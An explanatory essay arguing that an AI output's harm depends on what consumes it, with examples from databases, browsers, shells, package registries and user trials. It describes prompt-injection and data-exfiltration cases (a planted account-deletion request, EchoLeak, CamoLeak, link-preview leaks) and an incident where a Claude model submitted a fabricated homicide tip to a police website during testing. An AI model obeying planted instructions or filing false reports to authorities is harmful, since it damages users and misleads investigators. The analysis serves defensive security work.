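# Why the harm of an AI output depends on the systems that consume it

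## The claim and the terms it uses

AI systems output text, numbers, images and commands for other software. Much of the work of making them safe consists of judging these outputs one at a time. Filters and refusal training block those that look dangerous and let the rest through. This works only to the extent that the danger is visible in the output itself. On a rival view, harm depends on whatever receives the output and acts on it, so it can't be judged from the output alone. The string `delete_user(7731)` is a convenient test case.

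Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, use the string to discuss agents, meaning language models that call software tools as well as write replies. In one test they describe, a model had a tool for deleting user accounts, and the material it was reading contained a planted request to remove user 7731 as a demonstration of the account-deletion feature for quality testing. The original model refused. A version with extra training against planted instructions complied in 78% of attacks of this kind. Li and Zhao attribute this to the request containing none of the words that the training had linked with danger.

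That test concerns why a model emits the string. What the string then does depends on where it goes.

### One string, five destinations

If the output goes to a screen, an engineer reads it and the customer's account doesn't change. If it goes to a log file, a program adds a line to the day's activity record, and nothing more happens unless another program later reads the log and runs its lines as commands.

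If the string goes to a tool that can look up accounts but not delete them, the tool parses it as a command, passes the command to the database and gets an error. A tool with deletion rights parses the string in the same way but deletes the account. If that tool, with the same rights, is connected to a test copy of the database instead, it deletes a row only from the copy. The engineers rebuild the copy overnight, and customer 7731 logs in the next morning as usual.

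An *output* is anything an AI system sends outside itself, including an essay, a picture, or a tool call like this one. The output's *form* is everything one can check about it without knowing who or what receives it. Here the form includes the length, the syntax of a function call with a whole number in the brackets, and the word "delete". The form is identical in all five cases.

A *consumer* is the program, person, institution or AI model that receives an output and acts on it. When the output goes to a screen, the consumer is the engineer reading it. *Authority* is what a consumer is permitted and able to do, such as delete records, spend money or run code. The tool that deletes the account and the tool that gets an error differ only in their authority. Authority doesn't explain the difference between the live database and the test copy, because the tool has the same rights in both cases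 and only its surroundings differ. The *downstream context* is the consumers of an output together with their permissions, their knowledge and the state of the world they act in.

Knowledge belongs on that list because many consumers are people. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, imagine a calendar agent whose user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the appointment. The same details would have told nobody anything new if the agent had sent them to the user as a reminder. Doshi and colleagues therefore base their privacy rule on the recipient. Each email must leave out whatever is private with respect to the person who gets it, which a list of forbidden words could not ensure.

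### Harm as a function of three things

The function $H(o, c, w)$ gives the harm that follows when consumer $c$ receives output $o$ while the world is in state $w$.

The output $o$ is the exact sequence of characters emitted. `delete_user(7731)` and `delete_user(7732)` have the same form for most purposes, but they are different outputs with different victims. The consumer $c$ includes everything about the recipient that affects what it does, including how it interprets what it receives, its authority and its beliefs. Where one consumer passes its result to another, $c$ stands for the whole chain. The state of the world $w$ is the set of relevant facts, known or not, such as whether account 7731 exists, whether there is a backup, and whether the customer asked to leave.

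For the running example, let $H$ count the live accounts that customers lose against their wishes. With $o$ fixed as `delete_user(7731)`, it takes these values:

| Consumer | State of the world | $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer reading a screen | Engineer takes no action | 0 |
| Program that writes a log | Nothing else reads the log | 0 |
| Tool without deletion rights | Live database | 0 |
| Tool with deletion rights | Live database, no backup, customer wants the account | 1 |
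| Tool with deletion rights | Live database, customer asked to close the account | 0 |
| Tool with deletion rights | Test copy | 0 |

Li and Zhao call an action over-privileged when it exercises authority that the user did not grant. They also ask whether the controlling instruction came from the user or from an untrusted source. In $H$, both the grant and the origin of the instruction are part of the surroundings, and neither appears in the seventeen characters. $H$ is broader than their formula because it also covers harm from actions within the grant, such as deleting the wrong customer.

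Safety engineers have long reasoned this way about machines. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of finding hazards in complex systems such as aircraft. In one worked example, an automatic controller sends a brake command to the wheels. The aircraft needs that command during the landing roll, but the same command during takeoff can make it run off the end of the runway. Leveson and Thomas write that whether the command could be unsafe is "impossible to assess without considering the context", and that engineers would simply leave out any command that was unsafe in every context. They also insist that the context be the true state of affairs, not the controller's belief about it, which is the reason for keeping $w$ separate from $c$. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies their definition of an unsafe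 command unchanged to advanced AI systems.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

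### The argument in steps

1. An output has effects only through something that processes it.
2. Different consumers, or one consumer in different circumstances, turn the same output into different effects.
3. Harm is a matter of effects.
4. So the output alone does not fix the harm.
5. So a bound on outputs bounds harm only if the consumers are also limited.

Premise 1 is close to a truism if reading counts as processing. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases, and two from November 2024 show how broad "processing" has to be. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The student consumed the output by reading it, without any software executing it. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their revenue. The outputs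 were ranked lists of links, and it would be hard to point to a dangerous one. The harm depended on many readers clicking on high-ranked links, and on outlets that relied on those clicks for revenue. Allmendinger and colleagues allow for this by coding whether a harm arises in the system's own capabilities, in its interaction with people or in its wider effects on society.

The table establishes premise 2 for one string. If harm were a function of the output alone, that function would have to equal both 0 and 1 for `delete_user(7731)`. The pattern is not limited to deletion commands. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, has a category for outputs that appear normal where the agent produces them but become unsafe once another system interprets them.

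Opponents mostly dispute premise 3, since many people hold that some content is harmful in itself. Li and Zhao agree about content but deny that the same is true of actions.

The move from step 4 to step 5 also needs some care, because harm could vary between consumers and still never exceed a modest ceiling, in which case a bound on outputs would be enough. But harmful consumers are easy to build. A programmer can write a short script that wipes a database on receiving the letter "k". An *output-side bound* is a limit on which outputs a system can emit, stated without reference to the consumer, such as "never emit the word 'delete'" or "emit one letter at a time". Such a bound shrinks the range of $o$ but leaves $c$ and $w$ unrestricted, so the worst case over all three may be as bad as before. The script is contrived, and nobody should assess a product by imagining the most absurd consumer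 a customer could connect to it. But it shows that an output-side bound needs a companion statement about the consumers before anything follows about harm.

Even a bound that permits no output has this problem. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a command can be unsafe, and the first is that the controller fails to send it. An aircraft that relies on automatic braking is in danger when the brake command does not come.

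An *unconditional guarantee* holds whatever the consumer is and does. "The word 'delete' never leaves this system" can be one. A *conditional guarantee*, such as "No customer will lose an account", holds only if stated assumptions about the downstream context are true. One such assumption is that no tool accepts `remove_user(7731)` as another way to request deletion.

### Claims that are easy to confuse with it

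The output still matters, since $o$ is one of the arguments of $H$. If the output is `get_user(7731)` instead of `delete_user(7731)`, the customer keeps the account, even with the same live database and the same tool with deletion rights. The output may also be the only thing a developer controls. Leveson and Thomas argue similarly that the designers of a plant that could release toxic material should work on preventing the release, because they cannot control whether the wind carries it towards people.

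In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety lies outside the model. They observe that a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious page, can be word for word the same as an ordinary email about a deadline. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write all such emails only by refusing ordinary ones too. They still say that testing and aligning models is useful, and Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), disputes only the scope of their conclusion.

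The argument does not excuse the developer either, because $H$ is a claim about what harm depends on, not about who is responsible for it. A company that sells an agent together with a deletion tool has chosen both the model and the system that consumes its output. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers ought morally to bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from beneficial ones, though they concede that the law has no ready way to make developers do so. Allmendinger and colleagues link an incident to an organisation if it provided or deployed the system, so one incident can be linked to two companies.

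A third mistake is to conclude that every output is equally dangerous because some consumer could use it to cause harm. Some consumers are more likely than others, so a more sensible measure is the average of $H$ over the contexts an output will plausibly meet, weighted by their probability. On that measure, instructions for making a nerve agent score far higher than instructions for making soup. Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, takes roughly this approach. Under the guidance, Claude should weigh how probable, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, and how vulnerable they are. Claude should also take more care in consumer products than in the bare developer interface, because vulnerable people are more likely to be using them. In effect, the model has to guess $c$ and $w$ from inside the conversation.

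Users seem to make the same estimate. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use language models regularly, participants treated ordinary errors as a nuisance and considered outputs harmful only when they could do real damage "if acted upon". One participant had received advice to sterilise laboratory frogs with ethanol, which would have killed the frogs.

### Why the question has become practical

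Some proposals for regulating AI would let a system operate only if its developer can show in advance what it can and cannot do. The campaign group ControlAI, in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, wants to forbid the development or deployment of any AI that lacks a safety case, which the group describes as a robust argument for why the AI will not use the capabilities of concern. A US bill from September 2026, which Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It has not become law.

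*Bounded operation* means that a system's possible effects stay within limits specified in advance. A regulator of this kind would ask a developer to demonstrate it. The literature behind the word also focuses on effects. *Bounded AI might be viable*, by Mateusz, starts from Adam Shimi's description of AI alignment as the problem of dealing with an uninterruptible impact of unknown size on the world.

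A developer under such a rule will be tempted to list a system's output types instead of its effects, because output types are much easier to list. An engineer's blog post, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, shows the appeal of this approach. It describes a system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", and concludes that fears of a superintelligent escape are misplaced for that deployment, however clever the model inside. This is surely right for an app that just shows its answer to a person, and the post credits the safety to the whole system rather than to the AI. But suppose a food factory connects the same system to a machine that decides which packets get an allergen label. A wrong answer could then put someone in hospital, even though the possible outputs are the same.

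## How software turns the same text into different actions

A program that acts on text typically *parses* it first, splitting it into parts according to a grammar. It then *binds* the names among those parts to real things such as files, tables or functions. Before acting, it may check whether it has the authority to do what the text describes.

Parsing `delete_user(7731)` gives a function name and a whole number. Binding then connects the name to a piece of code, and the number to a row in whatever database the tool's settings point to. Those settings determine whether a customer record or a test record is deleted, and the model that wrote the string may never have read them. The database then checks the permissions of the account the tool logged in with. It normally has no information about who wrote the string, so it treats a model's request the same as an engineer's. A logging program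 stops after parsing, because its grammar treats everything up to the end of the line as one piece of text, which leaves no names to bind.

### One string in four programs

Suppose a shop's AI assistant summarises its rule for reordering products as `stock<target`. A human reader will take this to mean that stock has fallen below its target.

If a website inserts the string into a page, the visitor's browser displays only the word "stock". In HTML, the language of web pages, a `<` directly before a letter opens a tag, an instruction to the browser such as `<b>` for bold type. The browser treats `<target` as the start of a tag it doesn't recognise and doesn't display it.

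Another program might append the string to an unfinished database query, `SELECT name FROM products WHERE`. In SQL, the query's language, `<` means "less than", so the database lists every product with stock below its target.

A spreadsheet shows the string exactly as the assistant wrote it, because the string doesn't start with the equals sign that marks a formula. If the assistant had started the string with one, the cell would show TRUE or FALSE, provided the sheet had cells named `stock` and `target`.

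The last program is a shell, which runs typed commands. In a shell, `<` means "take the input from this file", so the shell looks for a file called `target` and feeds it to a program called `stock`. On most computers neither exists and the user gets an error message, but if both exist, `stock` runs.

Software can treat data as instructions when the data contains characters that a language reserves for its syntax. SQL puts apostrophes around text, so a program that inserts names directly into its queries will look up a customer called O'Brien by sending the database `WHERE name = 'O'Brien'`. The database takes the second apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to parse `Brien'` as more SQL. The query fails, and the only harm is that O'Brien can't log in. But if the text after that apostrophe had been valid SQL, the database would have run it.

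### Why no encoding is safe everywhere

The usual cure is *escaping*, which means rewriting the reserved characters so that the consumer treats them as ordinary text. In HTML, `&lt;` stands for a `<` that the browser should display and not obey. Here is what happens to the assistant's string in each program before and after HTML escaping:

| Consumer | `stock<target` | `stock&lt;target` |
|---|---|---|
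| Browser | Shows "stock" | Shows "stock<target" |
| Database | Lists products below target | Reports an error |
| Spreadsheet | Shows "stock<target" | Shows "stock&lt;target" |
| Shell | Tries to run `stock` | Tries to run `stock`, `lt` and `target` |

Escaping text for the browser fixes the web page but adds `&` and `;`, which both separate commands in a shell, so one command has become three. Escaping for SQL also causes problems elsewhere. It doubles the apostrophe in O'Brien, and the resulting `O''Brien` appears with both apostrophes on a web page and becomes OBrien in a shell.

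Encoding text without any reserved characters doesn't guarantee that every program will read it as intended. Hexadecimal writes each character as two symbols from 0–9 and a–f, so `.1` becomes `2e31`, which a spreadsheet reads as a 2 followed by 31 zeros. A more basic problem is that hardly anyone can read hexadecimal, so some program has to decode the text before it is useful, and the original characters are then interpreted under the original grammar again. The programmer therefore has to know which program will consume the text and choose the escaping for that program.

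### Changing the consumer

Escaping changes the text on its way to the consumer. Programmers often do better by changing the consumer itself.

With a *parameterised query*, the program first sends the database a query with a placeholder for the value, `WHERE name = ?`. The database parses the query before it receives the value, so it treats O'Brien as seven characters of data, and it would treat any other string the same way, even one containing SQL. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, points out that this method depends on the database being able to distinguish commands from values. A language model receives instructions and documents as one stream, so it has no separate place for data.

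The gap in a parameterised query can hold a value but not a condition. If the program puts `stock<target` in the gap for a customer's name, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds nobody. Parameterised queries therefore don't help when the assistant's job is to write the query itself, but a read-only account does. If a user asks such an assistant for a query that deletes every table, the database parses it and finds the tables, but rejects the query because the account has no right to delete them. The account can still read any data its rights cover, so keeping data private requires narrower read rights.

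The usual change for model-written code is to run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with temporary files and often no network connection. Nobody can predict in general what a program will do from its text alone, so the sandbox limits what the program can reach, much as the test copy of the customer database does.

In the notation $H(o, c, w)$, a parameterised query changes how $c$ interprets $o$, a read-only account reduces the authority of $c$, and a sandbox replaces most of $w$ with disposable resources. None of these measures changes the string $o$. Microsoft (2025), describing how it protects its own assistants, calls a defence deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack fails, however unpredictable the model. Fine-grained permissions can give such a guarantee. Microsoft describes its classifiers for detecting planted instructions as probabilistic, and it designs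 its systems on the assumption that some will get past them.

### OWASP's entry on output handling

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, lists the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The fifth, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, is insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's outputs before they go to other components. OWASP reasons that people who can influence a model's prompt can also influence its output, so connecting that output to a program gives them indirect access to the program.

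The entry's examples include output that goes straight into a shell, a database query, a file path or an email template. In one scenario, a general-purpose chatbot passes its reply, unchecked, to an extension that also has administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance.

OWASP distinguishes improper output handling from *overreliance*, which is when people or systems depend too much on the accuracy and appropriateness of a model's output. Buying too many umbrellas because the shop's reordering rule is wrong is overreliance, whereas a browser dropping half of a correct rule is improper output handling. The two problems have different remedies, and improper output handling would remain even if the model were perfectly accurate.

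The entry makes seven recommendations. Developers should treat the model like any other user and validate its responses before they reach internal functions. They should follow OWASP's general standard for verifying application security, encode output before returning it to users, and choose the encoding by destination, such as HTML encoding for a web page and SQL escaping for a database. They should also use parameterised queries, set a strict content security policy (a browser rule that limits where a page can load material from), and log outputs to spot unusual patterns. None of the seven involves changing the model. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice and adds that developers should never execute output automatically and should keep privileges low to limit the damage from a failure.

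OWASP (2026) ranked improper output handling tenth in the new edition of its LLM Top 10, published on 3 August 2026. It was second in 2023 and fifth in the previous edition. The latest drop was the largest on the list, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes it to other risks becoming more urgent. According to Invicti, the ranking takes account of recorded incidents for the first time. The 6,639 incidents that OWASP could classify count for a quarter of the result, and a vote among practitioners counts for the rest.

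The entry now also covers terminals, the windows in which programmers type commands, and displays that automatically fetch material an output refers to. Certain sequences of control characters change how a terminal behaves, for instance by changing the colour of the text. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that such sequences can also produce fake prompts and, on some terminals, run code. Whether a text is safe to print can therefore depend on the make of terminal.

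Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. This is the risk that a model's tools have more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs. It matches the third of the four steps, while improper output handling mostly concerns the first. In OWASP's September announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says that people securing AI must assume it will sometimes fail or be fooled. He wants enforceable controls on what these systems can access, decide and do.

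### When displaying a reply is an action

Even in a chat window, where a person reads the reply and decides what to do, software can act on the reply automatically. If the reply contains the web address of an image, many chat windows fetch the image to show it. The request goes to the server named in the address and includes the rest of the address. If the address contains private data, whoever runs that server receives the data without the user clicking on anything.

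Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and other office programs, had a flaw that could leak confidential data. The security company Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs what happened. Text from outside the organisation could lead Copilot to put confidential data into an image address in its reply, and the chat window sent that data out when it fetched the image. A window that displayed replies as plain text would have leaked nothing from the same reply. Copilot had a filter that removed outside links from replies, but the chat window accepted some link formats that the filter did not recognise.

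Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, without customers having to act, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral mention one change that removes embedded images and some links from incoming material. At least part of the fix therefore affects what the model reads, not what the window does with its reply.

GitHub's repair of a similar flaw is a clearer example. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports a weakness, discovered in June 2025, through which GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, could leak private source code. GitHub stopped the chat from displaying any images on 14 August, according to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*. After that, the chat would not load the image even if a reply contained the same image address. Users lost all images in the chat, including harmless ones, which is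 a large loss, but the rule is easy to check.

The order in which software processes an output can matter too. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a 2026 flaw in the enterprise version of Microsoft's Copilot, which had a step to clean up unsafe output, but the image request went out before that step ran.

Messaging apps raise the same problem when people use them to talk to AI agents. Many of these apps preview linked pages, and to build a preview they contact the page's server, just as a click would. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an AI agent, was exposed in this way under its default settings for Telegram. A message containing a malicious link leaked data as soon as it arrived. Changing one line in a settings file turned previews off, and the same message then leaked data only if the user clicked the link.

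### Package names that nobody has registered yet

Binding can change long after a model has written its text. Programmers build much of their software from *packages*, ready-made code that they download from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes invent package names. The command to install a package that doesn't exist produces an error message, but if a stranger has registered the name in the meantime, the same command downloads the stranger's code, which may be malicious. The outcomes differ only because the registry has changed, since the model's output, the programmer's computer and the installing program's permissions are the same in both cases.

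In an experiment presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and counted references to packages that did not exist. On average, these made up 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open-source ones. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which repeats the experiment, reports that registering a package name takes little more than an email address and that neither language's package registry reviews first uploads.

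Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and collected 199,840 responses. Each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of its package references, about the same rate as commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek's open model, at 4.8%, fell within the range of the closed ones. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so a package registered under one of those names could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov tested the models without tools, and an agent that looks up names before using them might do better.

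Small models that people run on their own computers invent package names far more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of the package names it gave. The version with 6.7 billion parameters invented 13% of its names in Python, compared with 36% for the smaller model, but it still invented 45% in Rust.

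Whether a package name counts as invented depends on the date it is checked against. Churilov at first compared the models' names with package lists from 2025, and so wrongly counted packages that had appeared between the lists and the test as invented. The final version checks each name against the live registries and counts it as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it. It also removes names that were correct where the model used them but would have been wrong elsewhere. For example, `sklearn` is the correct name for loading the Python package `scikit-learn` in a program, but not for installing it. Corrections like these lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

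Few of the invented names have become dangerous so far. Of the 2,282 names in Churilov's data, 25 were registered about six months later, and at least one of those had carried malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them. At least 23 other names the models suggested had hosted malware before the experiment, until the registries removed it. If a programmer had followed one of these suggestions, the same command would have been harmless before the malware was uploaded, dangerous while it was available, and harmless again after it was removed.

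*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names its small local models invented already existed on PyPI, either as low-quality packages occupying the name or as lookalikes of real packages. This is compatible with Churilov's lower figure, which leaves out names that already existed when the model wrote them. But it shows a weakness in the obvious safeguard of checking that a package exists before installing it. The check rejects an invented name only while the name is unregistered and therefore harmless, so a name that an attacker has registered will pass.

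The registries can block a name for everyone, which neither the model's developer nor the programmer can do. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team an earlier list of commonly invented names, the team replied that its existing rules left only 41 of them open to registration.

### Ordinary bugs in other people's software

A security engineer may object that none of this is specific to AI, since programs mishandled apostrophes long before language models existed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the Copilot leak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Auth0's *Trusting AI Output?* describes improper output handling as the return of classic web vulnerabilities.

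The objection is correct, and it is a good reason to look for the remedy in the system that consumes the text. When a program misreads the name O'Brien, engineers fix the program, which they have known how to do for decades.

The objection doesn't settle who can vouch for the fix. Microsoft and GitHub each controlled both an assistant and the window that displayed its replies, so each could change the window, test it and tell customers that the problem was gone. A company that sells access to a model usually can't see the programs its customers connect to it. It can recommend parameterised queries, but it can't certify that a customer uses them, or that next year's version of the customer's software still will. The security company Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, argues that a component cannot limit the damage from its own failures, so someone else has to build the checks that contain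 it. Mend.io sells such checks and has an interest in saying so, but the Telegram case supports the argument, because OpenClaw's output was the same with previews on and off.

Developers can sometimes influence how software they don't own handles their app's output. Slack, a workplace messaging app, fetches all links in messages from users and apps by default, according to documentation quoted in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. An app can turn this off for its own messages by sending two extra settings with them (Willison, 2024). This safeguard works as long as Slack continues to offer and apply the settings.

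## How people and other AI models act on what they read

The only way to find out how people and language models respond to a text is to show it to some of them and observe what they do, because no written rules specify their response. Browsers, databases and shells, by contrast, follow written grammars. An engineer can look up the rules of SQL to find out what a database will do with `stock<target`, and those rules also cover strings that nobody has typed yet.

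For a parser, the output, the consumer and the state of the world together settle what happens next. For a reader, it is more realistic to say that they settle a probability for each possible action $a$, written $P(a \mid o, c, w)$. The harm to expect is then an average over actions,

$$\sum_a P(a \mid o, c, w)\, h(a, w),$$

where $h(a, w)$ is the harm that action $a$ does when the world is in state $w$. Researchers can estimate these probabilities from a sample, but they can't list every response in advance, and even a clean sample leaves room for rare ones. If $n$ readers see an output and none of them does anything harmful, the true rate of harmful responses could still be about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. So a hundred harmless readings can't rule out a rate of 3%. They also concern only one output and one kind of reader.

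### Patients with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student whose severe headache starts suddenly at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider.

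The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups could chat with a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. Each group produced 600 responses.

| Who names a condition, and when | Share naming a relevant one |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 90.8–99.2%, depending on the model |
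| Model, in a chat with a participant | 65.7–73.2% |
| Participant, after the chat | Below 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a chatbot. The models alone chose the correct course of action in 56.3% of cases on average. Participants with a chatbot did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The table shows two separate losses. Part of the first occurred because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The second loss came after the model replied. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly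 better than picking from the suggestions at random. The figures also imply that in at least 47% of the chats where a model named a relevant condition, the participant did not report one.

The trial is a flawed test of whether harm depends on the consumer, because participants didn't all read the same text. They typed their own questions and got different replies. Two of them described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The fall from about 95% to below 34.5% therefore reflects changes in both $o$ and $c$. Only the second loss isolates what readers did with a correct suggestion.

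The models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, but are unsure whether real users would benefit. The participants were role-playing, too, and someone with a real headache might panic or read more carefully.

Simulated patients, which a developer might use to avoid such trials, did not predict how real patients performed. Bean and colleagues had a language model play each patient and consult the same chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones, and their success in a scenario was unrelated to people's success in it. Exam questions were also a poor guide to how users performed. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

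### Novices in a laboratory and at a computer

Two trials with models from 2025 studied another group of readers, novices attempting biological work that could be misused. Their results differed sharply.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

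In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scores from experts without models were available for four sets of problems, and novices with models beat those scores on three.

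The two trials used models of about the same generation, and both control groups could search the web. Safety filters can't explain the gap, because Hong and colleagues had removed them and still found the smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues' participants mostly worked with safeguards in place, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

A better explanation is that the readers had to do different things with the text. At a computer, a novice only has to recognise a good answer from the model and submit it, while in a laboratory the same novice has to turn a paragraph into several days of skilled manual work. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that they needed to see how to do the work more than they needed facts about it.

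There is less evidence on skill. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing or prompting language models, whereas Hong and colleagues gave all of theirs four hours of training. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience with biology or language models changed how much the models helped, though they could check this on only one task because too few people succeeded at the others.

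Factors other than the reader explain some of the difference. The models in the laboratory trial often gave wrong details for one task, which is a fault in the output. The two trials also measured different things, and completing a chain of tasks is much harder than answering a single question correctly. Only nine people finished the chain, so Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit. There were signs of one, since people with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the likely improvement at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that range is well below 4.16.

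In both Zhang and colleagues' study of novices and Bean and colleagues' study of patients, models working alone often did better than people working with them. When the subject is dangerous, this gap makes the public safer. But it is unreliable protection, because it shrinks as people learn to use models well and may vanish when someone hands the whole job to an agent.

### Customers who promise not to think

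Some people agree to act on text almost as a parser would. *Commodity Futures Trading Comm'n v. Vartuli* (2000), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, concerned customers who had paid thousands of dollars to do so.

AVCO sold a trading system named Recurrence, first as a book and later as software that took in live prices for Swiss franc futures and displayed signals to buy or sell. Its advertisements told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing" and warned that they would need a "lack of ego". Customers who didn't want to place the orders themselves could have a broker from AVCO's list do it. The advertisements claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704, a figure that came from simulated trades. People who followed the signals with real money lost substantial amounts.

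A "sell" signal on a screen doesn't lose anyone money until someone phones a broker. The customer acted on the output, as the tool with deletion rights did, and AVCO had done what it could to keep the customer from judging the output first, as a reader normally would. It couldn't remove that judgement entirely, because a customer who had lost enough money could always stop following the signals.

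The court agreed that AVCO and its owner, Anthony Vartuli, had broken commodities law, and it upheld the order to give up their profits. But it reversed part of the ban on their activities because the ban also covered distributing Recurrence as speech, and the lower court had not done the analysis required before banning speech. Later courts cite the case for the principle that a communication is not protected speech if it works without "the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient".

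On that principle, the legal status of the signals depends on how the recipient uses them. An economist who studied them out of curiosity would be reading speech, while a customer who obeyed them would be receiving something closer to a command to a machine. Legal protection is separate from harm, since protected speech can do damage and unprotected commands can be useful. But the court had to look beyond the words on the screen, and some of its evidence came from the seller's own advertising. A company can't program how people respond to its output, but it can tell them how to use it, which makes it partly responsible for how they do.

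### A false tip in a police inbox

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and performing them. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page contained no description of a suspect, and the model left the name and contact fields blank.

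According to Anthropic's account in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

The Philadelphia police website marked the fake homicide tip as spam and did not forward it, so no homicide investigator acted on it. As a further safeguard, police procedure requires a person to review every tip, according to FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*.

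The tip's wording is unremarkable. It would have been harmless in a file of made-up examples, and from a real witness it might have helped solve a murder. It was dangerous because it was false and went to people whose job is to take such statements seriously. A filter that used only the text would have had trouble blocking it without also blocking tips from honest witnesses.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with several other incidents and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The police replied that their safeguards had limited the impact but did not make the act less serious. Anthropic was referring to the harm that occurred, which is $H$ for the inbox the tip reached. The police position makes more sense as a claim about the average of $H$ over all the inboxes such a tip might reach, including some with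 worse spam filters. Officials did not explain why the filter caught this tip, so an outsider can't tell whether it would have caught one with a name and a phone number.

Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The model's intent matters for deciding how to retrain it, but would have made no difference to a detective, who would have had only the text.

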